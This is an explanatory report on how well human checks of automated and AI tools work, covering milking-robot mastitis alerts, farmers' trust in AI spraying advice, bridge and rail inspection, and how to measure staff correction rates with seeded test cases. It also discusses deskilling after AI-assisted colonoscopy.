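EU rules require producers to inspect the milk at every milking. On a farm with milking robots, the software has to do this and separate abnormal milk without the farmer, so false alerts can waste milk as well as time. The farmer decides what happens to the cow.

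In 2019 and 2020, Bausewein and colleagues compared the robots' warning lists with technicians' examinations. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Make of robot | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | 61.4% | 89.3% | 19% |
| GEA | 75.9% | 79.2% | 11% |
| Lely | 78.2% | 86.2% | 18% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood | 67.6% | 92.2% | 17% |

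Together, the robots flagged about 170 of the 239 cows with clinical mastitis and roughly 900 cows without it. A farmer who examined every flagged cow but no others would still have missed about 3 in 10 of the sick ones. Manufacturers may have improved their systems since then.

Some of the wrong alerts may still have been useful. Robots of every make were more likely to flag a cow without clinical mastitis if her last two monthly milk tests had shown a raised cell count, which can indicate a hidden infection. Bausewein and colleagues advise farmers to combine the robot's data with these monthly tests and a daily look at the cows. The tests could help a farmer decide which cows on a long list to examine first, but a cow with a sudden severe infection may have had normal results a few weeks earlier.

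### How many alerts do farmers check?

In *Survey on dairy farmers‘ management practices* (2023), 68% of 47 Bavarian farmers with milking robots said they checked the warning lists twice a day. They spent a median of five minutes a day on this. One robot milks about 60 cows, and at the rates in Bausewein and colleagues' test it would list about nine of them. Five minutes allows about half a minute per listed cow, enough to read the entry but hardly enough to find and examine the cow.

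*On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* recorded what farmers did over a year with 24,012 alerts about changes in cows' eating time, lying time and activity. Farmers believed 55% of the alerts and doubted 8%, but they went to look at the cow for only 21%. This means they believed at least a third of all alerts without checking the cow. The share of alerts checked ranged from 2% to 45% across farms.

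Distrust explains little of why farmers ignore alerts. A farmer may believe an alert that a cow has been eating less but already know why, or may have no time to look. Farmers ignored more alerts as time went on, and were more likely to check when they received no more than 20 a day. A daily limit might therefore lead to more checks, provided the software puts the most urgent cows first.

Farmers who ignore most alerts can miss many sick cows, even if they choose well which alerts to check. In a 2013 study, farmers on seven Dutch farms checked only about 3% of their mastitis alerts over three weeks. Of the cows they checked, 67% had clinical mastitis, whereas the study's figures imply that fewer than one in ten of all the alerts were correct, so the farmers were clearly good at picking out sick cows. But they checked so few that they missed 74% of the mastitis cases the system had flagged.

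### Fungicide advice from a person or an AI

Crop farmers can often ask a human adviser instead of using a tool. In *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) asked 250 German farmers how they valued advice from each on when to spray wheat against fungal disease. A conference paper on the same survey, *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiment.

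In the survey, each farmer made three choices between a human adviser and an AI tool. For both, farmers saw how often following the advice had improved the economic result in the past, which was 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. They were told that everything else was equal, including the data they had to supply and the wait for an answer. They used a slider to show how much they would pay.

Most of the farmers valued the AI as much as the adviser only if it performed 11% to 30% better. If the two performed equally well, they preferred the AI only if it cost 21% to 56% less.

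If an adviser is right 90% of the time, even a perfect AI tool can be only 11% more accurate. Taken literally, the 11% to 30% range therefore implies that many farmers would never value an AI tool as highly as a good adviser. But the largest gap farmers saw in the survey, 95% against 85%, was about 12%, so most of that range depends on the statistical model extending the trend correctly.

Massfeller and colleagues call this preference a cognitive bias, but part of it may be reasonable. Most of the farmers had had good or excellent experiences with their own adviser over the past five years and rather bad ones with older decision tools. They were told in the survey to assume that the AI performed as well as the adviser, but they may not have believed it. An adviser who has visited a farm for years may also know about a damp hollow or a patch of poor soil that a general tool would miss. The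 choices were also hypothetical, so farmers risked neither money nor a crop.

Other people's opinions may also influence farmers' decisions. Most of the farmers thought that neither their colleagues nor their farming friends would want them to use an AI tool for fungicide decisions. Massfeller and colleagues also suggest that farmers want tidy, healthy fields because these show others that they farm well. Neighbours who can see a diseased field from the road can't tell whether a healthy one was sprayed needlessly.

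### The risk of not spraying

Farmers who follow a tool's advice could use much less fungicide. Massfeller and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Lázaro, Makowski and Vicent in which decision support tools halved fungicide use compared with spraying on fixed calendar dates, without increasing the risk of disease. The tools did this mainly by predicting when a spray would be most effective.

Many of those tools were older ones that did not use AI, and spraying on a fixed calendar is easy to improve on. The result doesn't show that a tool would do better than a farmer or adviser who regularly inspects the crop. EU farmers are supposed to spray only once an infestation reaches a certain threshold. The meta-analysis also provides little evidence on how much fungicide farmers would save if they overrode the tool whenever they felt uneasy.

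A simple example shows why they might. If money is the only concern, spraying pays when:

probability of disease × loss it would cause > cost of spraying

Suppose spraying a hectare costs €50 and prevents a loss of €250 if disease occurs. Spraying is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 20%. If a tool estimates the probability at 10%, it should advise against spraying. If 100 farmers with one hectare each are in this position, spraying would cost them €5,000 in total, while not spraying would cost them €2,500 on average. The advice is good, but about 10 of the farmers will lose €250 each after following it.

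A farmer who can absorb that loss, or has many separate fields, should usually follow the advice. A farmer who is close to missing a loan payment may reasonably spray anyway and treat the €50 as insurance. But research that Massfeller and colleagues cite suggests that farmers tend to give too much weight to the risk of losing a harvest, so some of this caution probably goes beyond what their finances require.

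Compensation for failed advice could make it easier for farmers to spray less. Massfeller and colleagues mention a scheme from the chemical company BASF that combines an AI tool for wheat fungi with compensation for farmers who followed a recommendation that failed. This reduces the farmer's risk, regardless of who is legally liable for the lost crop. But a scheme that covers only farmers who follow the tool also gives them a reason to follow it when they have seen something in the field that it missed.

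### Checking and editing a recommendation

American surveys suggest that farmers and their advisers want to keep control of the decision. *Understanding farmers' engagement and barriers* surveyed 312 farmers in South Dakota about decision support tools. Joosse's *Building Trust in AI Farming Tools* (2024) reports that the farmers were asked to rate statements, including one that they still needed to check the tool's recommendations in the field.

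The researchers then grouped the farmers by their concerns about cost, data security, their own knowledge and whether they could trust the tools. The largest group (70%) worried mostly about the first three and somewhat about trust. Another 22% were very worried about all four, and only 2% were broadly trusting.

The survey presents the need for field checks as a possible barrier to adoption. But checking is part of the job for a farmer who makes the final decision, and a campaign that persuaded farmers not to worry might also persuade them to stop checking. A farmer who says a check is necessary may still not make one. The dairy farmers left many alerts unchecked even though they believed them.

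In a separate experiment, more than 2,000 North American crop advisers chose between hypothetical AI tools. The University of Vermont, whose researchers took part in the study, reports that the advisers preferred tools that let them edit recommendations, adjust the system to local conditions and verify the results in the field. They also preferred tools that use satellite data and need little manual input over more accurate ones that require a lot of data from the farm.

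These preferences partly conflict. A tool that needs little data from the farm has less information about the field, so the adviser's own check matters more even as the tool saves them effort. Being able to edit the tool's advice makes it easy for advisers to act on what they find. For example, an adviser can accept a fertiliser plan but reduce the amount on a strip beside a stream. If they could only accept or reject the plan, they would have to discard a mostly good plan or approve a flawed one.

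### One harvest a year

A dairy farmer can learn within four days whether most mastitis alerts were right, while a crop farmer may wait months and still not know whether the advice was right. *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers* (2022) describes crop management as a series of decisions that farmers repeat each growing season, in weather that varies from year to year.

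This makes it hard to judge a tool from experience. If a farmer follows one recommendation a year for 10 years, a tool with the best success rate in the German survey, 95%, has a 60% chance of never failing (0.95 to the power of 10). A tool with the worst rate, 85%, has a 20% chance. So a farmer could see the better tool fail once and the worse one never fail.

The farmer would also have to recognise a failure. If the farmer follows the tool's advice not to spray and disease breaks out, the loss is obvious. If the farmer sprays against that advice and the crop stays healthy, the reason may be the spray or dry weather, so a needless spray often looks like a success. Over the years, even an observant farmer can learn from this one-sided feedback to spray more than necessary and to trust the tool too little.

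Farmers can get better evidence by trying new practices on small plots first, which *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers* describes as typical. A farmer who sprays most of a field and leaves one strip unsprayed can compare the two under the same weather. If the strip stays healthy, the spray was probably unnecessary. One strip is weak evidence about other years, and the farmer risks losing part of the crop on it. Neighbours can learn faster by pooling their results, but the gain is smaller than the number of farms suggests, because a wet summer affects them all.

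### Diagnosis apps and chatbots

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pezego-HITL* that apps that identify a crop disease from a photograph don't explain how to treat it, which product to use or how to apply it safely. The apps also don't account for national pesticide rules. A farmer can therefore get the right diagnosis and still make a harmful decision.

Chatbots can offer a full plan, which is useful but gives the farmer more to check. *AgroAskAI* (2025) tested its own farm chatbot against ChatGPT and CROPWAT, an irrigation program, using questions the researchers had prepared. Sixteen of the farm chatbot's answers named specific support projects or institutions, compared with four of ChatGPT's. When asked about managing water in Kitui, Kenya, ChatGPT briefly mentioned planting pits and mulching, and CROPWAT covered only irrigation.

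More local detail can make advice easier to act on, but the comparison doesn't show that farmers who received more detail made better decisions. Detail can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A German wheat grower can ask an adviser about a strange recommendation, while a smallholder may have nobody to ask. Li and colleagues report that Ghana has very few extension officers (public agricultural advisers) for its number of farmers, and that many farms are remote.

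Li and colleagues' system tries to solve this by having officers check the AI's advice. A language model drafts advice on a pest, and software compares the draft with a database of registered pesticides, permitted doses and suitable growth stages. A local officer then approves or edits the draft before it reaches the farmer. The officer therefore decides whether the advice is sound, and the farmer decides whether to use it.

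To save time, the system also reuses advice that an officer has approved for an earlier case. The crop, pest and growth stage must match exactly. The software then calculates a score:

score = 0.6 × geographic match + 0.4 × similarity of the damage descriptions

If the score is at least 0.83, the farmer immediately gets advice that an officer approved earlier for someone else's field. This happened for 59.6% of queries in the tests. If the locations match perfectly, the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575, where 1 means identical. If a farmer has mistaken one pest for another, the exact match leads to approved advice for the wrong pest, and no officer looks at the new case.

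Li and colleagues tested the system on 1,240 simulated queries, and 94% of its answers followed every safety rule. A language model judged the answers, after the researchers had compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found good but imperfect agreement.

The researchers also surveyed 30 extension officers and 36 farmers, who had tried the system at training sessions and demonstrations. Such a survey can show whether people find a tool usable and trust it, but not whether they would recognise bad advice in a damaged field or whether their harvests would improve. A field trial could compare farmers who receive reused advice with farmers whose cases an officer reviews individually, and an agronomist could visit both groups to identify the pest.

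If officers cannot review every case, the advice could include a check that farmers can do on their own. For example, it could describe a similar-looking pest that needs a different treatment and where to look for it on the plant before spraying.

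## How reliable is inspection when an AI tool marks defects and a person decides?

Unlike a farmer who gets an alert about a particular cow, an inspector may have to look over a whole bridge, a stream of bags or many miles of track, nearly all of it sound, before there is anything to decide. Inspection therefore combines search (finding a possible defect) with judgement (deciding whether it is real and whether it matters). Zhou describes baggage screening as searching an X-ray image for forbidden items and then making a yes-or-no decision.

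An inspector can miss a hairline crack by failing to notice it, which is a search error, or by noticing it and taking it for a scratch, which is a judgement error. For some products, judgement is harder than search. Klein (2026), in *Automated Visual Inspection*, gives the example of asphalt roof shingles, which are uneven by design. An irregular patch may be normal texture or a blister, and if the software marks every irregular patch, the inspector still has to tell them apart. Klein works for a company that sells inspection software, so this example is more useful than the article's performance figures. The article reports a "detection accuracy" for an aircraft glass factory, for example, but not how many defective panels the system missed.

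### What the tool takes over

AI tools mainly take over the search for defects. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose this division of work for factories in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, based on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology providers. Software examines samples continuously and labels each one. People look at a sample when an alert prompts them or when they choose to, and they can confirm or override the label. A person who responded only to alerts would do no searching. Oppermann and colleagues have not yet tested the model.

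The earlier formula for final accuracy, applied only to defective items, gives the share of defects that the tool and the inspector catch together. Suppose the tool marks 80% of defects, and the inspector accepts 90% of those and catches 40% of the defects the tool missed. Together they catch 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 80%. If the marks make the inspector look less carefully elsewhere, that 40% might fall to 20%, but the total would fall only to 76%, so a manager who watched the total might not notice the change.

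The same lapse does much more damage when the tool cannot detect a type of defect. The inspector is then the only safeguard, so the share of these defects caught falls from 40% to 20%.

### How much do inspectors find without a tool?

The best-known test of unaided inspectors is the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001). Forty-nine inspectors from 25 American state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven test bridges. In one task, 42 of them closely inspected part of a disused bridge in Pennsylvania and noted every defect they found. The researchers had added two defects, a crack in a small weld and a missing rivet head.

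| Defect | Inspectors who reported it |
|---|---|
| Failing paint | 100% |
| Corroded girders and other members | 98% |
| Mineral deposits from the deck | 69% |
| Bearings in an abnormal position | 50% |
| Severely corroded rivet heads | 45% |
| Impact damage | 17% |
| Cracked weld (added) | 7% |
| Missing rivet head (added) | 5% |

Almost all the inspectors reported damage that covered the whole bridge, but only three found the crack and only two found the missing rivet head. Most said they had been as thorough as in their normal work, so lack of effort does not seem to explain the misses. However, the bridge was so corroded that small defects were easy to overlook. The Federal Highway Administration reports that only 3.9% of the study's weld inspections correctly identified a crack.

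If every inspection had an independent 7% chance of finding a crack, it would take ten inspections to have a better than even chance of finding it. In practice it could take more, because a crack that one inspector overlooks is probably hard for the next one to see too.

The few inspectors who found the added defects may have searched differently. Three quarters of them used a flashlight, compared with 48% of all inspectors and 22% of those who reported nothing beyond paint and corrosion. Half of them had mentioned beforehand that such a bridge might have weld cracks, compared with 24% overall. Only about four people found the added defects, so these differences are weak evidence at most. Experience did not clearly help. The inspectors who reported nothing beyond paint and corrosion had worked in bridge inspection for an average of 11.9 years, compared with 9.2 for the whole group, but that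 difference could be due to chance.

Judgement also varied. In the routine inspections, inspectors rated the condition of each main part of a bridge from 0 to 9, and the same part received four or five different ratings on average. The researchers' statistical model predicts that only 68% of ratings fall within one point of the average. Some of this variation may arise because inspectors noticed different defects, but all of them could see the general state of the bridge. A tool that marked more cracks might therefore not make the ratings more consistent.

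These results mean that a tool could be useful even if it found only half of all weld cracks, because it would still do far better than the inspectors did. They also show that the human check may give little protection, since an inspector can climb up to a marked weld and examine it closely but will rarely find a crack that the tool left unmarked.

### Why rare defects are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target object. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. These volunteers were not professionals, but a 2013 study by Wolfe and other colleagues found the same effect in newly trained airport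 screeners.

The usual explanations are that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target. A mark could help them search by giving them a place to look, but it would not necessarily reduce the evidence they need to call what they see there a target.

AI marks also change how common defects are among the items a person sees. Suppose 100 of 100,000 factory parts are defective, and a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

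| | Defective | Good | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Marked | 90 | 4,995 | about 1 in 57 |
| Unmarked | 10 | 94,905 | about 1 in 9,500 |

Defects are much more common among the marked parts than before, which should make the inspector less likely to miss them. Among the unmarked parts, they are almost ten times rarer. If the low-prevalence effect holds at such low rates, a good tool makes the defects it misses harder for a person to catch, even if that person looks at every part as carefully as before. This is an inference from the laboratory results, not a measured effect. Experiments at a rate of 1 in 9,500 would be slow and expensive because a participant would have to look at thousands of images to see a single defect.

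An employer could ask inspectors to examine only the marked parts, which would save time but miss all ten defects among the unmarked parts. The employer could instead add test parts with known defects to the unmarked ones, so that inspectors find defects there more often.

### What wrong marks do to inspectors

Controlled experiments that give AI marks to working bridge, track or weld inspectors are hard to find. The most detailed recent results come from video games. In *Experiment Report*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025) recruited 276 people online, nearly all of them gamers, to look for visual defects in game screenshots, such as missing textures or objects passing through walls. Each person saw 40 of the 800 test cases, ten in each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether participants saw a description of the scene and a verdict on its defects from the 2024 model GPT-4o, and whether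 they received background information about possible defects and the game's design.

Participants scored 41.3% of the available points without the AI or background information, 43.8% with background information alone, 62.7% with the AI alone and 64.4% with both. Background information alone made no clear difference. The effect of the AI depended heavily on whether the AI was right.

| What the AI did | Score without help | Score with AI | Score with AI and background information |
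|---|---|---|---|
| Described and judged the image correctly | 41.3% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Described it correctly but misjudged the defect | 37.0% | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| Described it wrongly and misjudged the defect | 30.6% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| Missed a defect and called the image clean | 34.8% | 24.6% | 35.7% |
| Reported a defect in a clean image | 27.3% | 26.3% | 21.8% |

The fourth row is the closest to a crack that the AI fails to mark. When the AI called a defective image clean, participants scored about 10 points lower than without it, a loss of almost a third. With background information, they did about as well as people without any help. That information may have given them a reason to keep searching, but some of it also came from the AI, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of the information from that of the AI.

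The second and third rows suggest that an accurate description can help people notice when the AI's verdict is wrong. A participant who reads that a character's foot is below the floor can check the picture and recognise the defect, even if the AI has put it in the wrong category. If the description is wrong too, nothing in the AI's output points to the true defect. For physical inspection, this would favour tools that report what they measured, such as the width of a gap, and where they measured it, over tools that report only a verdict.

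On average, the benefit still far outweighed the harm. The AI added about 27 points when it was right and took away about 21 when it made the worst kind of error, so even if all its errors were of that kind, they would have to affect more than half of the cases to cancel the gain. But a railway or an airline may care less about the average than about missing a few dangerous defects that its inspectors would have caught without the AI.

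Game testing differs from physical inspection in ways that affect these results. About 90% of the images contained a defect, which may help explain why participants so often reported defects in clean images, with or without the AI. Participants also spent only about nine seconds per image and had no training as testers. Professionals might be better at resisting the AI's wrong verdicts, but they would also see far fewer defects to keep them alert.

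There is evidence from working inspectors in airport security, where explosives detection systems mark areas of an X-ray image and screeners decide whether to search the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied how two kinds of error affect screeners. A false alarm marks a harmless bag, while a miscue marks a harmless spot in a bag that has a real threat elsewhere. Frequent false alarms can lead to alert fatigue, according to Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*. CASRA (2025), a Swiss centre for security research, reports that miscues can reduce detection. A screener who finds a bottle of shampoo at the marked spot may assume the bag is safe and stop searching.

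If a tester records only whether the system raised an alarm on a dangerous bag, as is usual, a miscue counts as a correct detection even though it draws attention away from the threat. A useful test should also record whether the mark was in the right place.

### How many track inspections can a machine replace?

American railways want to use automated tools to reduce human inspection. Federal rules require people to inspect most main track visually twice a week. Railways also use track geometry systems, which ride on a train and measure, for example, whether the rails are level with each other and the right distance apart. These systems mostly measure the track rather than recognise defects in pictures, so they are automation in a wider sense than AI. They raise the same question because they cover only part of what an inspector looks for.

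In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked for permission to reduce visual inspections to two a month if a geometry system also tested the track monthly. That December, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) partly granted the request with a five-year waiver that allows one visual inspection a week. This reduces visual inspections from 104 a year to about 52, while the association had asked for 24.

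Under the waiver, a qualified employee reviews the automated system's data, and every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it erroneous. The employee therefore needs a reason to dismiss an alert, whereas a Copenhagen dispatcher could ignore one by doing nothing. Staff must then confirm each defect on the track. The railway must protect the most serious defects as soon as the reviewer has validated them, and the others within 24 hours. Because these deadlines run from the review, the agency also requires a prompt review.

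A railway loses the right to inspect less often if the geometry system finds more than 2 defects, or more than 0.1 serious defects, per 100 miles tested. It must then return to two inspections a week until its defect rates improve. The agency rejected the industry's proposal for a two-month grace period.

The railways and the track workers' union both support automated track inspection but disagree about what it can replace. The railways argue that it finds defects earlier, exposes fewer inspectors to injury and frees them for riskier stretches of track. In FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, an opinion piece, a spokesman for the railways' association says it has reduced geometry defects by 90% in some cases. The union, quoted in the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), says that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that only a person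 can detect the rest. It wants more automated inspections in addition to the existing visual ones.

The two figures can both be true because they measure different things. The industry's figure covers only the defects that the system can measure, and comes from its most favourable cases. The union's figure covers what people are able to detect, not how much they do detect, and it is unclear whether it counts types of defect or actual defects. The bridge study shows how large the gap between what people can detect and what they do detect can be. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety after shocking number of accidents* describes an example from the railways, the 2021 derailment of a passenger train in Joplin, Montana, which killed three people. Federal investigators concluded that the company's inspector had probably missed track defects because of his workload.

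As a rough calculation, suppose both figures are right and all defects are equally common and dangerous. The system could detect 26 of every 100 defects, and a 90% reduction in those would remove about 23. Halving visual inspections would cancel that gain if it allowed the other 74 to increase by about a third. Nobody has independently measured whether they would increase by that much. The railways could also get the gain from automated testing without cutting visual inspections, so evidence that the technology works does not show that the cut is safe.

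Both sides also have an economic interest in how often track is inspected. Fewer inspections save the railways money but may eliminate union members' jobs. Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* reports that the agency had earlier refused requests to expand automated programmes and proposed a rule to keep them from eliminating jobs. Union members sent the agency photographs and reports of defects they had found. *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision* (Cardwell, 2025) presents these as proof that fewer inspections would create a serious risk. Such examples show that inspectors find defects that matter, but not how many would have become dangerous in the three or four extra days before the next inspection.

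### Evidence from the tracks

Earlier trials did not settle the question. From 2018, the large freight railways tested different combinations of automated and visual inspection, and the Federal Railroad Administration concluded that automated testing could improve safety. But several railways never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results could not show what happens when people inspect less. A working group of the agency's advisory committee met 11 times and ended in 2024 without agreement. The agency now says the waiver is a way to collect the data it needs to confirm the industry's claims.

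People could easily misread those data. According to the union, the waiver took effect on August 2, 2026, for Norfolk Southern's track through Altoona, Pennsylvania. Trains derailed there on August 11 and October 23, after two earlier derailments that year. The company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. If so, neither the derailments nor a year without them would be evidence about the effect of reducing inspections.

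Where railways do reduce inspections, the limits that can end the reduction cover only geometry defects. A line could stay well within those limits while loose bolts or rotten ties went unnoticed. The railways must also report the defects their inspectors find, but people who inspect half as often may find fewer defects even if there are more of them. Derailments are a more direct measure but too rare to reveal a modest change. If a group of lines normally had ten track-caused derailments a year, an increase to 13 could easily be due to chance.

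The agency's own inspectors are a better source, and it can compare their findings with the railways' reports. It can suspend the waiver if the two differ significantly. The comparison would be stronger if the lines that get fewer visual inspections were chosen at random. Under the waiver, the railways propose the lines, and they may well start with those in the best condition.

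## How can an organisation tell whether the human check works, and keeps working?

An organisation can easily count how often staff override the tool, but this count doesn't show how often they are right to do so.

### Same override rate, different results

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and is right 95% of the time, so it makes 50 errors. Two inspectors each override 50 of its answers, but one overrides all the wrong answers and the other overrides only right ones.

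| Inspector | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only errors | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Overrides only right answers | 0 | 50 | 90% |
| Overrides 5% at random | 2.5 | 47.5 | 90.5% |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 95% |

The earlier accuracy formula can be rewritten to include the override rate, *o*:

final accuracy = *a* − *o* + 2 × (1 − *a*) × *c*

As before, *a* is the tool's accuracy and *c* is the correction rate, the share of the tool's errors that the person corrects. If inspectors override 5% of this tool's outputs, final accuracy is 90% plus a tenth of *c*.

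The override rate sets an upper limit on the share of the tool's errors that staff correct. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and staff override it in 1%, they correct at most one error in five. A sudden change in the override rate is also worth investigating, but a fall from 5% to 2% may mean either that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking.

### What to record

Campagner and colleagues propose measures that combine the person's first judgement, the AI output and the final decision. Once the right answer is known, these three records show how the advice affected the decision.

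| First judgement | AI output | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gave up a right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the person |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person kept a wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Neither caught the problem |

A large number of cases in the second row suggests that staff defer too readily, while a large number in the fourth suggests that they hold too firmly to their own view. Cases in the last row require a different tool or extra information, because neither the person nor the AI detected anything wrong. A log kept only for legal reasons may not include the first judgement, and without it nobody can tell these cases apart.

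Researchers often measure reliance on AI by recording a person's decision before and after the AI's advice, but they seldom test professionals. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Most used this method, but 20 of the 22 tested novices.

Asking staff for a first judgement also changes the work, because people who have committed to an answer may treat the advice differently. If staff normally see the AI output first, an organisation can instead hide it in a random sample of cases and compare the results with cases where staff saw it. This shows the average effect of the advice without changing how staff handle the other cases.

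### Seeded test cases

In ordinary work, nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong, so an organisation can place seeded test cases, for which it already knows the right answer, among normal cases and see whether staff catch the errors in them.

Airports have long done something similar by projecting pictures of forbidden items onto X-ray images of real bags. Schwaninger and Wales point out in *One year later* that the idea is older than airport screening. They quote a 1964 text in which Broadbent says people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

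Testing a human check on an AI tool also requires cases where the tool's output is wrong. The best source is the tool's own past errors, because invented errors may be easier to spot. These should include missed problems, false alerts and marks in the wrong place. The organisation should report a correction rate for each type, since staff may be good at dismissing false alerts but poor at finding what the tool missed. The test should also include cases that the tool got right, because otherwise an inspector who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

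### How many test cases?

The number of seeded errors needed to estimate a correction rate at 95% confidence is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) / *d*²

where *d* is the margin of error. A correction rate of 50% requires the most cases, so it is the safe assumption before testing. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. If staff then correct 48 of 96 seeded errors, the confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. A margin of 5 points requires about 384.

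The 96 seeded errors give a single estimate. Separate estimates for missed problems, false alerts and misplaced marks would take about 288, and separate estimates for each of ten inspectors would take about 960. At one seeded error per inspector per day, a team of ten would reach 96 in two weeks, but one inspector would need almost five months.

Pooling the team's results is therefore quicker, but it can hide one person who catches almost nothing. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results over enough test images drawn from a large, representative collection. At one European airport, about 100 images per screener gave a reasonably reliable individual score, provided the images were hard enough. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Showing the same ten images to ten people produces 100 answers but reveals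 little about other kinds of error.

The organisation needs to measure how often staff reject the tool's right answers more precisely than how often they correct its errors. If a tool is right 95% of the time, rejecting 1% of its right answers cancels the gain from correcting 19% of its errors. Measuring a rejection rate of about 1% to within one percentage point takes roughly 380 cases.

### Looking where nothing was flagged

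Seeded cases test for kinds of error that the organisation already knows about. To discover other kinds, someone has to examine a sample of real cases that the tool did not flag, preferably with a better test than the routine one and without knowing what the tool found.

This works well when the problem is fairly common, as in the test of the Bavarian milking robots, where technicians examined cows whether or not the robots had listed them, but it is much harder when problems are rare. In the factory example from the previous section, the tool marked 90 defective parts and left 94,915 parts unmarked, ten of them defective. A random sample of 1,000 unmarked parts would most likely contain no defects, but that result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the defect rate among unmarked parts is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, about 285 unmarked parts would be defective, and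 the tool would have found less than a quarter of all defects.

A more efficient sample would include many parts that scored just below the threshold for a mark and fewer of the rest. Inspectors would find more defects this way, and the factory could still estimate the total because it knows what share of each group it sampled. It shouldn't skip the low-scoring parts altogether, because those include the defects that the tool missed with the most confidence.

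### Following up what happened later

Many organisations learn what happened only in the cases they acted on. In the earlier inspection example, the inspector accepted 90% of the marked defects, but the tool and the inspector together caught only 80% of all defects. A company that followed up only marked items would see just the first figure.

Better follow-up tracks everyone who was examined, including those who were cleared. The Swedish screening trial did this by also counting cancers that appeared after a clear result. A manufacturer could trace customer complaints back to individual parts, and a farm could record illness in cows that never set off an alert. These records are incomplete too, because a customer may throw away a faulty product without complaining.

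Follow-up is also slow, so a result that takes two years to arrive reflects the staff, workload and software of two years ago. Successful early treatment can also make a correct alert look false, as with the German dairy cows. An organisation needs both seeded tests, which give faster results, and outcomes, which show whether those results matter in practice.

### When tests mislead or cause harm

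Staff may recognise test cases, for instance because an image has appeared before or looks edited, and then do better on the tests than in their real work. A large collection of test cases helps, as do occasional covert tests that resemble real cases in every way. At the European airport mentioned above, scores on projected images did predict how well screeners performed in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through the checkpoint.

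Tests can also mislead because they make problems more common. In the factory example, only about 1 in 9,500 unmarked parts is defective. If the factory adds one seeded defect for every 500 parts, inspectors will encounter defects about 20 times as often, which should make them less likely to miss one. If the tests continue all year, inspectors should also catch more of the real defects. If the tests last only a month, the result will probably overstate how well inspectors perform in the other eleven months.

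Seeded errors can also make the tool seem worse than it is. If staff see 50 seeded errors along with 50 real ones, they may start to reject more correct answers. Telling them after each seeded case that it was a test avoids this and gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

Some tests are dangerous. A cracked part planted on a production line may reach a customer, a fake emergency call may delay help for a real patient, and an invented finding in a medical record may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The organisation therefore needs a way to stop every test case before it triggers action. It should never falsify the AI output for a patient awaiting a decision. Hospitals can use old scans with known outcomes, and emergency services can use recorded calls in training sessions. Those tests are safer but less realistic, because staff know nobody is waiting for help.

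### Can people lose the skill to check?

A check that works in the first month may not work a year later. If people stop looking for problems themselves because the tool finds most of them, they may get worse at noticing what it misses.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

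Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study has serious weaknesses, though. It did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests the heavier workload may have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose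 a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

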